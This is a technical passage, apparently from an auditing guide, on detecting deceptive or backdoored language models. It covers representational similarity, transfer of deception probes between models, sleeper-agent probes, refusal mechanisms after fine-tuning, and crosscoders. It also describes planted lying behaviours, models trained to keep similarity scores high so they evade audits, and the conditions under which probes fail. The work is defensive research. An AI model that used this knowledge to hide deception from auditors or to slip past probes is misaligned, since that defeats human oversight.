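4. **Fix the settings.** Choose the prompts, layers, token positions and preprocessing before comparing any measures. Include prompts with the trigger to test whether the measure can register the behaviour at all, and score prompts without it separately, because a real auditor may not know the trigger.
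5. **Score each measure.** Compute every model's distance from the base. Report the AUROC for separating planted from harmless models, the correlation between distance and the rate of lying, and the weakest planted behaviour that exceeds every harmless model.
6. **Set a threshold for each layer.** *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning changed later layers most in all four models it studied. A single threshold would tend to raise false alarms in late layers or miss changes in early ones.
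7. **Test the threshold on something new.** Apply it to fresh harmless models and to a different planted behaviour. If the developer might want to deceive the auditor, also train some planted models to keep their similarity scores high, as Davari and colleagues did.

Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If none of 20 new harmless models exceeds the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than ones that arise during ordinary training, because the auditor trained the model specifically to produce them. A measure that misses even the strongest planted lie is unsuitable for the audit, but one that detects only the strong versions may still be useful if the auditor reports the weakest version it detected.

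## Looking for the same deception feature in different models

Suppose an auditor has a deception detector that works on model A and wants to know whether model B represents deception in the same way. A similarity score for the whole layer cannot answer this. As the four-input example showed, the score can be high even if a weak feature has been lost. A low score doesn't rule out a shared feature either. When Alpman and Altun fitted the best rotation and overall scale between pairs of language models on 600 sentences, the fit explained only about 32% of the variance in new sentences. Yet a direction that detects harmful requests still worked almost perfectly after they used the rotation to transfer it between models.

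The auditor can test the feature directly by translating model A's deception direction into model B's coordinates and checking whether it separates deceptive from honest prompts in B.

### Carrying a direction across

The test takes five steps:

1. Run matched deceptive and honest prompts through A, and compute the mean-difference direction w.
2. Run a few hundred neutral texts, the anchor inputs, through both models. Subtract each model's average anchor activation, which gives matrices A₀ and B₀ with one row per anchor.
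3. Fit a map Q that brings B₀Q as close as possible to A₀. If Q has to be orthogonal, this is the Procrustes problem, and Q can be rectangular when the models differ in width.
4. Compute Qw, with w written as a column. An activation x in B becomes xQ in A's coordinates, where its score is (xQ)w. This equals x(Qw), so Qw is A's direction in B's coordinates.
5. Score labelled test prompts in B with Qw, and compare the AUROC with that of a direction computed from B's own labelled prompts.

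Researchers usually report the share of above-chance performance that survives:

retention = (AUROC of A's direction in B − 0.5) / (AUROC of B's own direction − 0.5)

If A's direction reaches 0.80 in B and B's own reaches 0.90, retention is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%.

The anchors need no labels, and in the main test they should contain no deceptive prompts. With neutral anchors, the deception direction can transfer only if deception has the same relation to ordinary content in both models. Deceptive anchors would let the map align the two models' responses to deception directly, so a successful transfer would be weaker evidence that this relation is the same.

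A failed probe transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct. When transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, the probes scored 0.52, which is close to guessing. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.79, so the model contained information that the transferred probes failed to detect. An auditor should therefore never report that B lacks a feature without first training a probe on B.

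### Controls for wording, length and error

A carried direction can also succeed for reasons unrelated to deception. If the deceptive prompts contain words that the honest ones lack, the direction may be detecting only those words. A classifier trained on the text alone can test for this. On JailbreakBench, which contrasts harmful requests with benign ones, Alpman and Altun found that two text classifiers scored 0.76, while probes carried between models scored 0.95. A stricter test is to compute w from one style of deceptive prompt and try it on another.

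Instructions to lie usually make a prompt longer. Even after matching average lengths, the auditor should check that length alone doesn't predict which prompts contain those instructions. In Alpman and Altun's set of hard and easy maths problems, the two classes averaged 154.2 and 153.5 characters, but a classifier given only the length still scored about 0.60 to 0.63.

Lies are also false, so a supposed deception detector may respond to any wrong answer. To control for this, Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained one small GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless a trigger appeared, when it gave wrong answers, and a second model, the "naive liar", to give only wrong answers. Nyoma compared their residual rank, which is the share of the sum of an activation matrix's singular values that comes from outside the largest eight. It averaged 0.165 when the first model lied, 0.076 when it was honest, and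 0.077 in the naive liar, so wrong answers alone did not raise it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, genuine mistakes also had a higher residual rank than honest answers (0.208 against 0.176), which suggests that the measure partly tracks uncertainty. Nyoma's tests across models, described below, compare lies only with honest answers.

The auditor also needs a comparison with random directions. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models trained to behave dangerously when a trigger such as a particular year appears in the prompt. Most random directions were poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. An auditor who reports only the best of many layers, prompts or maps could likewise get a high score by chance.

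A final useful test is to apply the direction to the other model without any map. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, so a probe from one runs on the other without modification. Bakker and Louizos found that such probes performed at chance.

### What each map treats as irrelevant

The choice of map in step 3 is a choice of invariance.

| Map | Differences it treats as irrelevant | What happens to weak directions |
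|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal (Procrustes) | Rotations and reflections | They keep their relative size |
| Whitened rotation | Any invertible linear map | They count as much as strong ones, and so does their noise |
| Unrestricted linear map | Any invertible linear map of B (exactly so only without a penalty on large weights) | A penalty shrinks them |
| Relative representation, using cosines to the anchors | Rotations, reflections and the length of each vector | They count for little if the anchors barely vary along them |

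More flexible maps can match the anchors more closely, but they change the geometry that a probe depends on. *Multi-way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva et al., 2026) recommends orthogonal maps for probing because they preserve every distance and angle within a model. Maps based on CCA distort those distances but suit retrieval, where the aim is to find the same item in another model's space.

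Achara and colleagues also show how to compare more than two models. They rotate every model into one shared space, so six models need six maps instead of one for each of the 15 pairs. Translating from model A to model C directly then gives the same result as going through model B. In a test on image models, they chose two networks that aligned poorly when mapped directly, and translation between them improved steadily as better-aligned networks were added to the shared space. An auditor could use the same approach when the direct map between two language models fits badly.

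### Six language models

Alpman and Altun ran the most thorough comparison of these maps for safety probes. They used two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which give 30 ordered pairs. The anchors were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They took the last token's activation at 60% of each model's depth and used an orthogonal map to transfer mean-difference directions between models. The table shows results for the first 12 pairs, which involve only Qwen and Gemma.

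| Task | A's direction in B | B's own direction | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or benign request (hh-rlhf) | 0.978 | 0.980 | 99.5% |
| Unsafe or safe request (XSTest) | 0.970 | 0.976 | 98.8% |
| Hard or easy maths problem (MATH-500) | 0.776 | 0.787 | 94.6% |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.824 | 0.873 | 85.6% |

On the 18 pairs that include Llama or OLMo, retention was similar, at 99.0%, 96.5%, 94.4% and 86.6%.

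The headline range of 94% to 99.5% covers the first three tasks but leaves out TruthfulQA, the task closest to deception. Retention also depends on what it is measured against. B's own logistic-regression probe did better on TruthfulQA than B's mean difference, and retention measured against that probe was only 74%. On the maths problems, retention was 95%, but the detector used for comparison was weak, and part of its performance may come from length.

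The mean difference transferred between models better than logistic-regression probes tuned on the source model, which scored 0.91 on XSTest and 0.70 on the maths problems. Trained probes rely more on low-variance directions, which corresponded less well between models in all 120 combinations of model pair and task. These directions are also hard to estimate within a single model. When Alpman and Altun split the training data in half, the mean differences from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to 0.97, compared with 0.08 to 0.18 for probes that adjust strongly for the variance in each direction.

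A threshold does not carry over as reliably as a ranking. When the researchers set a threshold to give 5% false alarms on benign prompts from another dataset, the carried direction falsely flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. B's own direction falsely flagged 27%, so the main problem was the calibration data. When they set the threshold on XSTest's safe prompts instead, again at a 5% false-alarm rate, the carried direction caught 81% of unsafe prompts and B's own caught 86%.

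An auditor who has labelled prompts for B may not need a carried detector. On XSTest, the carried direction did no better than a probe trained on four labelled examples from B. It matched a probe trained on about 19 examples for hh-rlhf, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for the maths problems. For an audit, the result is mainly useful as evidence that the models arrange these properties alike.

### Why a closer fit transferred worse

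Alpman and Altun also carried the directions across with five other maps. They measured each map's fit by the cosine similarity between mapped and actual activations on held-out anchors. The other columns show the AUROC of the carried mean-difference directions over all 30 pairs.

| Map | Anchor cosine | AUROC, four tasks | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
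| Whitened rotation | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Orthogonal plus a small neural network | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Neural network alone | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Kernel ridge, a nonlinear version of ridge | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

All the alternatives fitted the anchors better than the orthogonal map but transferred worse. A shortage of anchors does not explain this, because the orthogonal map still transferred better with 20,000 anchors, reaching 0.89 against 0.87 for ridge regression. This was despite ridge explaining 66% of the variance in new sentences and the scaled orthogonal map only 41%.

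A map fitted by ridge regression can distort a direction that wasn't used to fit it. Suppose B is an exact copy of A, and the four inputs from the earlier example serve as anchors. Their squared values sum to 400 on the topic coordinate and 4 on the deception coordinate. Suppose also that topics were slightly imbalanced in the labelled prompts, which gave a mean-difference direction of (0.05, 1). This direction still separates deceptive from honest inputs perfectly.

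A ridge penalty λ multiplies each coordinate by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of that coordinate's squared values. With λ = 20, topic keeps 400/420, or 95%, of its size and deception keeps 4/24, or 17%. The direction becomes (0.048, 0.17), whereas an orthogonal map would have left it unchanged. Because topic varies ten times as much as deception, it now dominates the score, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75.

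Measurements on the real models agree with this account. The strongest quarter of the directions in the neutral text held 97% of its variance, so a map could fit the text well while fitting the other three quarters poorly. But 20% of the TruthfulQA direction and 40% of the maths direction lay in those three quarters. Ridge shrank the weakest quarter about seven times as much as the strongest. With 20,000 anchors, the cosine between the carried direction and model B's own direction averaged 0.43 for the orthogonal map and 0.09 for ridge.

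A close match between the directions is not necessary for detection, however. On the maths problems, the carried and native directions had a cosine of only about 0.13, or an angle of 83 degrees, yet retention was about 95%. To see how this can happen, let Δ be the difference between the class means in B, and let σ be the spread within each class along some direction at an angle θ to Δ. Detection depends on

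separation = ‖Δ‖ cos θ / σ

A direction with a cosine of 0.13 therefore works as well as Δ if the spread along it is 13% of the spread along Δ. The maths task also had only 108 training problems, so both directions were noisy estimates. A cosine of 0.13 is also larger than it looks, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

An auditor who judged sharing by the cosine alone would have wrongly rejected this case. But a high AUROC shows only that A's direction, after the map is applied, overlaps enough with whatever separates the classes in B, not that the two models use the same direction.

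The choice of anchors matters more than their number. Replacing the SQuAD sentences with an equal mixture of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text made no difference on the four main tasks, but it raised the AUROC of a probe that detects prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input) from 0.78 to 0.89 on an unfamiliar dataset. Using unlabelled TruthfulQA questions and answers as anchors raised the score on TruthfulQA from 0.81 to 0.86. Alpman and Altun caution that these anchors used the same template as the test, which contributed to the gain.

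### Relative representations

An auditor can also avoid fitting a map by using relative representations, which describe each activation by its similarity to every anchor. With 600 anchors, each activation in either model becomes a list of 600 numbers in the same order, so a probe trained on A's lists runs directly on B's.

Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one long vector and recorded its angle to each of 300 or 600 anchors, so they didn't need to find matching layers. On average, the carried probes kept 99% of above-chance AUROC for predicting which answer a model would choose and 91% for predicting which answer was correct. They kept 85% for detecting unsafe responses and 88% for predicting whether a maths solution would be right.

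When Alpman and Altun ran this method on their own tasks, it kept only 52%. Its AUROC over the four main tasks was 0.71, compared with 0.82 for an orthogonal map with the same kind of probe and 0.88 for an orthogonal map with mean-difference directions.

Some algebra suggests why. Suppose the similarities are plain inner products, and the probe is a mean difference. The list for an activation x in B is xB₀ᵀ, and A's direction in terms of the anchors is A₀w. The score is therefore

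xB₀ᵀA₀w

which is what a map of B₀ᵀA₀ would give in place of Q. The two matrices are closely related, since the Procrustes solution takes B₀ᵀA₀ and sets all its singular values to 1. A relative representation keeps those singular values, so it favours the directions along which the anchors vary most. In the toy example they are 400 and 4. The direction (0.05, 1) turns into (20, 4), and the AUROC again falls to 0.75. Cosines and angles also adjust for the length of each vector, but this does not remove the preference for strong directions. A trained probe can compensate within A, but only by magnifying small differences between similarities, where models agree least.

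The bias disappears if the anchors vary as much along the relevant direction as along the others. This probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, since Bakker and Louizos took their anchors from each task's own training data, while Alpman and Altun used SQuAD. Bakker and Louizos also found that transfer was worse when test prompts were far from the anchors. A probe for unsafe responses, transferred from curated prompts to real conversations in a different model, scored only 0.65.

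### Lies in three small models

Nyoma applied relative representations to lying, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and SmolLM2-1.7B. The models answered questions about 24 facts honestly, then falsely when instructed to play a character in a fictional story. Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarity to 48 neutral prompts, trained a probe on each model and tested it on the other two. Across the six transfers, the AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933.

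All the lies in this test came from one role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probe could have detected the role-play instruction instead of the lie. Nyoma added a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format in one model and tested on the other format in a different model had a mean AUROC of 0.821. Role-play wording cannot explain this result, but both formats told the model to mislead someone, so a probe that detects such instructions would also pass the test.

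Length is a more serious problem. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match the length of the lies, the AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2, in both directions, stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. The other four transfers, all involving Phi-3, collapsed or reversed. The AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the filler, so Nyoma could not tell whether length had produced the original result or the padding had spoiled the new one. Only one pair of models therefore gives clear evidence of a feature that does not depend on length.

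Relative representations did well here with neutral anchors, even though they did badly for Alpman and Altun. Several differences could account for this:

- The task was easier. Within Qwen, a probe trained on lies about geography had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about science and history. Instructions to lie change a prompt so much that even a method biased towards strong directions should pick up the difference.
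- Nyoma rescaled every similarity separately in each model, using the target model's own unlabelled examples. This stops a few anchors from dominating the score. Alpman and Altun kept the source model's scaling.
- The main test used the same wording for training and testing. Alpman and Altun also found a much smaller gap in such cases. With ordinary logistic probes and centred activations, relative representations scored 0.75 on TruthfulQA and the orthogonal map 0.73. The large gap appeared on unfamiliar prompt injections, at 0.61 against 0.85.

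Nyoma did not test an orthogonal map, so the study cannot show that relative representations are better than one for finding a shared deception feature. An auditor with neutral anchors should start with an orthogonal map and a mean-difference direction, then use relative representations as a second test.

### Carrying a steering direction

An auditor may also want to know whether the two models share a steering direction, which is a direction that changes a behaviour. Unless the map between the models is orthogonal, this requires a different calculation from the one for probes. Suppose B stores A's first coordinate at ten times the size and leaves the second unchanged. A probe with weights (1, 1) in A becomes (0.1, 1) in B, because the first weight must shrink to give the same score. A steering direction of (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B, because the same change in the first coordinate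 is ten times larger there. The cosine between the two results is only 0.20. Converting a probe from A to B therefore uses the map from B to A, as in the steps above, while converting a steering direction uses the map from A to B.

Sadeghi and Becker followed this rule for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts and compared each carried direction with the target model's own. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, while steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect. The probe kept more than the steering direction in 11 of 12 cases.

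This is only a tendency, since nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The target models' own probes were nearly perfect, which makes losses look small in AUROC. On a scale without this ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and still beat steering in nine cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than the models.

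In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) transferred a safety direction from language models to image generators. They computed the direction from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts and fitted the maps on 27,000 harmless texts. They then added the transferred direction to the activations of each generator's text encoder, which processes the prompt. The table shows results for two of the four image generators, with Llama-3.1-8B as the source. FID measures how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

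| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell: unsafe images | FID | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 29.2 | 30.4% | 31.7 |
| Random | 28.1% | 31.8 | 17.1% | 45.8 |
| Generator's own | 8.5% | 35.3 | 9.1% | 42.1 |
| Carried by ridge map | 11.0% | 35.5 | 10.5% | 42.2 |
| Carried by orthogonal map | 3.8% | 34.4 | 0.2% | 73.5 |

The random direction is an essential control because it nearly halved the unsafe images from Z-Image-Turbo, apparently by degrading everything the generator produced, though it barely affected Flux1-Schnell. The orthogonal map's 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo may also reflect degradation, because image quality fell sharply. The ridge result is better evidence of a shared direction. It reduced unsafe images almost as much as the generator's own direction at the same image quality, and it did better than the random direction on both measures.

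The experiment shows that models which process text share a direction for unsafe descriptions, and that image and video generators respond to it. Poppi and colleagues describe this as transfer from language models to the generators, but the encoders they steered process text, and two of the generators, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, use Qwen models as their encoders.

The lying direction Nyoma found did not work for steering even within Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding it to honest runs never produced a plausible lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it from lying runs never restored the truth. An auditor who finds a shared detection direction therefore cannot assume that steering with it will make either model more honest.

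### Deceptive text and deceptive models

The studies above use "deception" and related words for different things. In TruthfulQA, the label describes a statement that the model reads. In *Rift*, the model produces the false statement, but it is told to do so. Auditors worry most about a model that misleads people without being told to. A detector for false text may be useless in that case, because a model can process false text without lying.

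The difference affects transfer because two models can be given the same false statement but may lie on different prompts. Alpman and Altun examined this using sycophancy, which they defined as a model switching its answer to agree with the user. The label depends on the model, so the same prompt can be positive for A and negative for B. Across four models, B's own mean-difference direction had an average AUROC of 0.78, while the direction carried over from A had an average of 0.71. With logistic probes, AUROC dropped from 0.82 to 0.62.

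To find the cause, they added an intermediate test. They left A's direction in A, where no map could damage it, but scored it against B's labels:

| Mean-difference direction | All 300 prompts | Prompts where the user opposed both models |
|---|---|---|
| A's direction in A, with A's labels | 0.781 | 0.913 |
| A's direction in A, with B's labels | 0.758 | 0.800 |
| A's direction in B, with B's labels | 0.707 | 0.798 |

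On the prompts where the user's view went against both models' own answers, nearly all the loss appeared as soon as the labels changed. The models often gave in to the user on different prompts, and the map added almost no loss. Over all 300 prompts, 31% of the loss came from the labels and 69% from carrying the direction across, although the uncertainty was large and the prompts covered only 32 claims. A low score for a carried deception detector may therefore mean only that the two models deceive on different occasions. The auditor can check this by repeating the intermediate test.

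Probes can transfer between models even when the labels depend on the model. Bakker and Louizos scored each target model against its own behaviour, and probes carried over from another model predicted the target's choice of answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the options were visible in the prompt, and the models often agreed on the answer. Neither condition is likely to hold for deception that a model conceals.

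The sleeper agents Anthropic tested come closer to a model that deceives on its own, because their prompts contain no instruction to misbehave. The researchers computed a direction from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". This direction predicted whether a prompt would make the model write insecure code, with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method worked for sleeper agents built from several base models.

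However, the researchers fitted and tested each direction on the same model. They showed that the same method works on different base models, which is weaker evidence of a shared feature than a direction that still works after being mapped from one model to another. The prompts that triggered bad behaviour were also unusually easy to separate from other coding prompts. In the middle layers, the two groups differed along the direction of greatest variance, which helps to explain why even a lucky random direction did well. Anthropic warns that the training that inserted the trigger may have caused this separation, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might look different.

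Deception probes can also fail even when the model stays the same. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on five deception datasets, including role-play and conversational games, and tested each probe on the other datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, many probes that worked on their own dataset did poorly on the others, probably because they had learned features specific to the dataset they were trained on.

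Mahadik and Skapars then had the model answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and kept the three main directions along which the characters differed. Restricting probes to these three directions improved their performance on most datasets they hadn't been trained on, but sometimes worsened it on the datasets they had. A larger Llama model gave broadly similar results.

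Before looking for the feature in model B, an auditor should test whether the direction found in model A detects other kinds of lies in A. If a direction computed from role-play lies does not detect other lies in A, its failure to detect them in B is not evidence that the two models represent deception differently.

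## Checking whether fine-tuning changed a model's internal mechanisms

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights and normally keeps the same coordinates, so the auditor should first subtract one model's activation matrix from the other's without aligning them. Aligning them by rotation and subtracting again then shows how much of the change left the inputs' positions relative to each other intact.

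### Splitting the change into three parts

Let X and Y be the base and fine-tuned activations for the same n inputs, before subtracting any means. The squared distance ‖X − Y‖_F² is the sum of three parts:

- Shift: n times the squared length of the difference between the two average activations
- Rotation: the squared distance after centring both matrices, minus the squared Procrustes distance
- Remainder: the squared Procrustes distance

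If X and Y now stand for the centred matrices, the rotation part is

2(‖XᵀY‖_* − tr(XᵀY))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This can't be negative, because leaving the activations alone counts as a rotation of zero degrees.

Suppose fine-tuning doubled the deception coordinate in the four-input example, rotated all the activations by 10 degrees, and then added 1 to every second coordinate. The squared distance from the original activations is 20.4, with 4.0 from the shift, 12.4 from the rotation and 4.0 from the remainder. An auditor who started with the Procrustes distance would see only the remainder, about a fifth of the total.

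The rotation part is harmless only if the later weights compensate for it. If fine-tuning had only reversed the sign of the deception coordinate, the whole change would count as rotation, because the Procrustes distance allows reflections. But if the later weights were unchanged, the model would process deceptive inputs as if they were honest. To check whether the later weights compensate, the auditor can feed the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model's remaining layers, with and without the fitted rotation. If they do, the rotated activations should work better.

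As with any Procrustes fit to a small sample, the rotation can also fit noise, which overstates how much of the distance it explains. The auditor should fit it on one set of texts and measure the distance on another, using more activation vectors than coordinates. Ordinary text can easily supply enough vectors, since each token provides one. If the rotation increases the distance on the second set, it was fitting noise.

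Before relying on the split, the auditor should repeat it without the coordinates that take extreme values and rule out a deliberate rotation like SliceGPT's.

Fitting a rotation is of little use if the activations have hardly changed. In the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos tested, the activations changed by only 0.6% to 1.8% of their size.

### A rotated safety direction that still works

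Larger rotations did not break the base-model probes that Tsatsos applied to successor models. Each of the four base models had two successors. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from the base using 800,000 samples from its stronger R1 model. The other was the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. The table gives each model's results on XSTest.

| Base model | Base AUROC | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: change in AUROC | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUROC |
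|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The angle did not predict the change in AUROC. On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Small losses remain possible, since the confidence intervals for the distilled models on XSTest extend to a loss of 0.045 and are probably too narrow.

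Distillation rotated control directions about as much as the safety direction, so a rotation of 35 degrees does not by itself show that distillation targeted safety. Tsatsos built the 38 control directions in the same way as the safety direction, but from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from every possible split of the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three separated prompts by length, by whether they began with "How", and by whether they contained a capitalised word after the first. The length direction rotated further than the safety direction in every model family. An auditor who reports the rotation of a safety direction therefore needs controls like these.

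The probes also worked better on the distilled models than the angles would predict. AUROC can be converted into the distance between the two class averages, in units of the spread within each class:

separation = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the classes were equal, round clouds, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation. For the distilled models, this predicts 0.82 to 0.86, but the probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation achieved by the successors' own probes. One explanation is that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from four model families, and two of the four instruction-tuned models kept slightly less than predicted.

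The threshold was less reliable than the ranking, as it was for directions transferred between unrelated models. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. The auditor can reuse the direction but should recalibrate the threshold.

### Refusal depends on the training method

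Tsatsos tested whether models register that a request is unsafe, not what they do about it. Fine-tuning can leave a model's ability to recognise a harmful request largely intact and still change how it refuses. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests using three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning on example answers
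- The same training with added reasoning that explains why each request is safe or harmful
- ORPO, which trains the model to prefer one answer over another

Every fine-tuning method moved the refusal direction, computed from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, away from the base model's. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning.

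Directions do not show which components produce a refusal, so Nguyen and colleagues also used activation patching. This method copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. In the table, positive numbers mean that a component promotes refusal, and negative numbers mean that it suppresses refusal.

| Model | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
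| Llama-3.1-8B | An attention head in layer 30 suppresses refusal (−0.33) | The feed-forward part of layer 31 promotes it (+0.90) | Effects spread over several feed-forward layers |
| Gemma-2-9B | Similar positive effects in all tested components | Uneven effects, with the feed-forward part of layer 39 suppressing refusal (−0.44) | Similar positive effects in all tested components |
| Qwen3-8B | The last feed-forward layers promote refusal | The feed-forward part of layer 31 suppresses it (−0.36) | The feed-forward part of layer 32 promotes it (+0.48) |

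Similar behaviour on one test can hide these differences. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against Qwen trained with reasoning and 3.8% of the time against Qwen trained with ORPO. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, the rates were 36.6% and 18.8%. An auditor who has studied refusal in one fine-tuned model therefore can't assume that another fine-tuned version of the same base model refuses in the same way.

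The comparison has two weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues used a fixed random seed, so they could not measure how much runs of the same method differ. They also used different sets of prompts for ORPO (11,179) and supervised fine-tuning (20,000), so the data may explain some of ORPO's effects. The difference between training with and without reasoning is more convincing because it appeared in all three models.

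Patching did not identify the best place to intervene either. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, adding the refusal direction at layers 22 to 26, where it was most prominent, cut the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it at the five layers with the largest patching effects cut the rate by only 5.8 points.

### The layers that change most

Auditors may look for a new behaviour in the layers whose activations changed most. Li, Sen and colleagues tested whether those layers also contain the components that matter for the task (*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*). They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets for each task.

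They measured how much fine-tuning changed each layer's attention patterns, how well the task's answer could be read from each layer, and the CKA between the original and fine-tuned activations. For all models and tasks, CKA fell mainly in the last tenth of the layers.

Li, Sen and colleagues used edge attribution patching to find the important components. This method scores each connection between two components by estimating how much the output would change if the connection's signal were replaced with the one from a corrupted input, such as a film review with the emotional words masked. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections. When they actually replaced those signals, performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

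The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, generally not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. Li, Sen and colleagues call the relationship weak but give no correlation coefficient.

A fine-tuned model can rely on a component that the base model already had, so an important component may barely change. The residual stream also accumulates the output of every layer, so a change made in layer 5 can still be present, and larger, in layer 30. A CKA curve therefore shows where a change is visible, which may be later than where it began. Auditors should not use the size of a layer's change alone to decide whether that layer is responsible for the fine-tuned behavior.

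The study also tested whether fine-tuning on one task damages another that uses the same components. When the researchers froze the shared components during training, performance on the other task improved by 2% to 84% over ordinary fine-tuning in all nine cases. They did not test safety behaviour, but the result suggests that benign fine-tuning could damage a safety mechanism that shares components with the fine-tuned task.

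### How averages hide a narrow change

A distance or CKA score summarises all the prompts, so it can obscure a change that affects only a few. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation vector for nearly every prompt by 10% of its length, but moves it by 50% for the 1 prompt in 1,000 that contains a trigger. The root-mean-square change rises only from 10% to 10.1%. If the auditor ranks the prompts by how far their activations moved, those with the trigger will be at the top, provided the collection includes them.

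A narrow change can also be small on each prompt. If it moves the activations for many prompts in the same direction, it will show up in the shift between the average activations. If it affects one weak feature that appears on scattered inputs, it may not show up in either that shift or a list of the largest changes, and the auditor then has to separate the activations into features.

### Training one dictionary for two models

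A crosscoder does this for both models together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic as preliminary work. It extends the sparse autoencoder, and training takes four steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record the activations at one layer for every token.
2. Use an encoder to turn each pair of activation vectors into a single list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero.
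3. Rebuild the base model's activation as the sum of fⱼdⱼ over all features, and the fine-tuned model's as the sum of fⱼd′ⱼ, plus a constant offset for each model.
4. Adjust the encoder and the vectors to reduce the errors in both reconstructions, plus a penalty of λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖) that keeps the features sparse.

The two models share each feature's strength but have separate vectors for it. If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, training should shrink the base vector dⱼ towards zero. Researchers measure this with the relative norm:

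½ × (1 + (‖d′ⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖dⱼ‖, ‖d′ⱼ‖))

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature shared if this number is between 0.4 and 0.6, exclusive to the fine-tuned model if it is 0.9 or more, and exclusive to the base model if it is 0.1 or less. A feature can therefore count as exclusive to one model even if its vector in the other model is a fifth as long as its vector in the first.

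The angle between a feature's two vectors is also informative. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that most shared features point in nearly the same direction in both models, and that those that don't may be "same features, used differently". If fine-tuning rotated a feature by 35 degrees, its two vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.82.

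### Features that only look new

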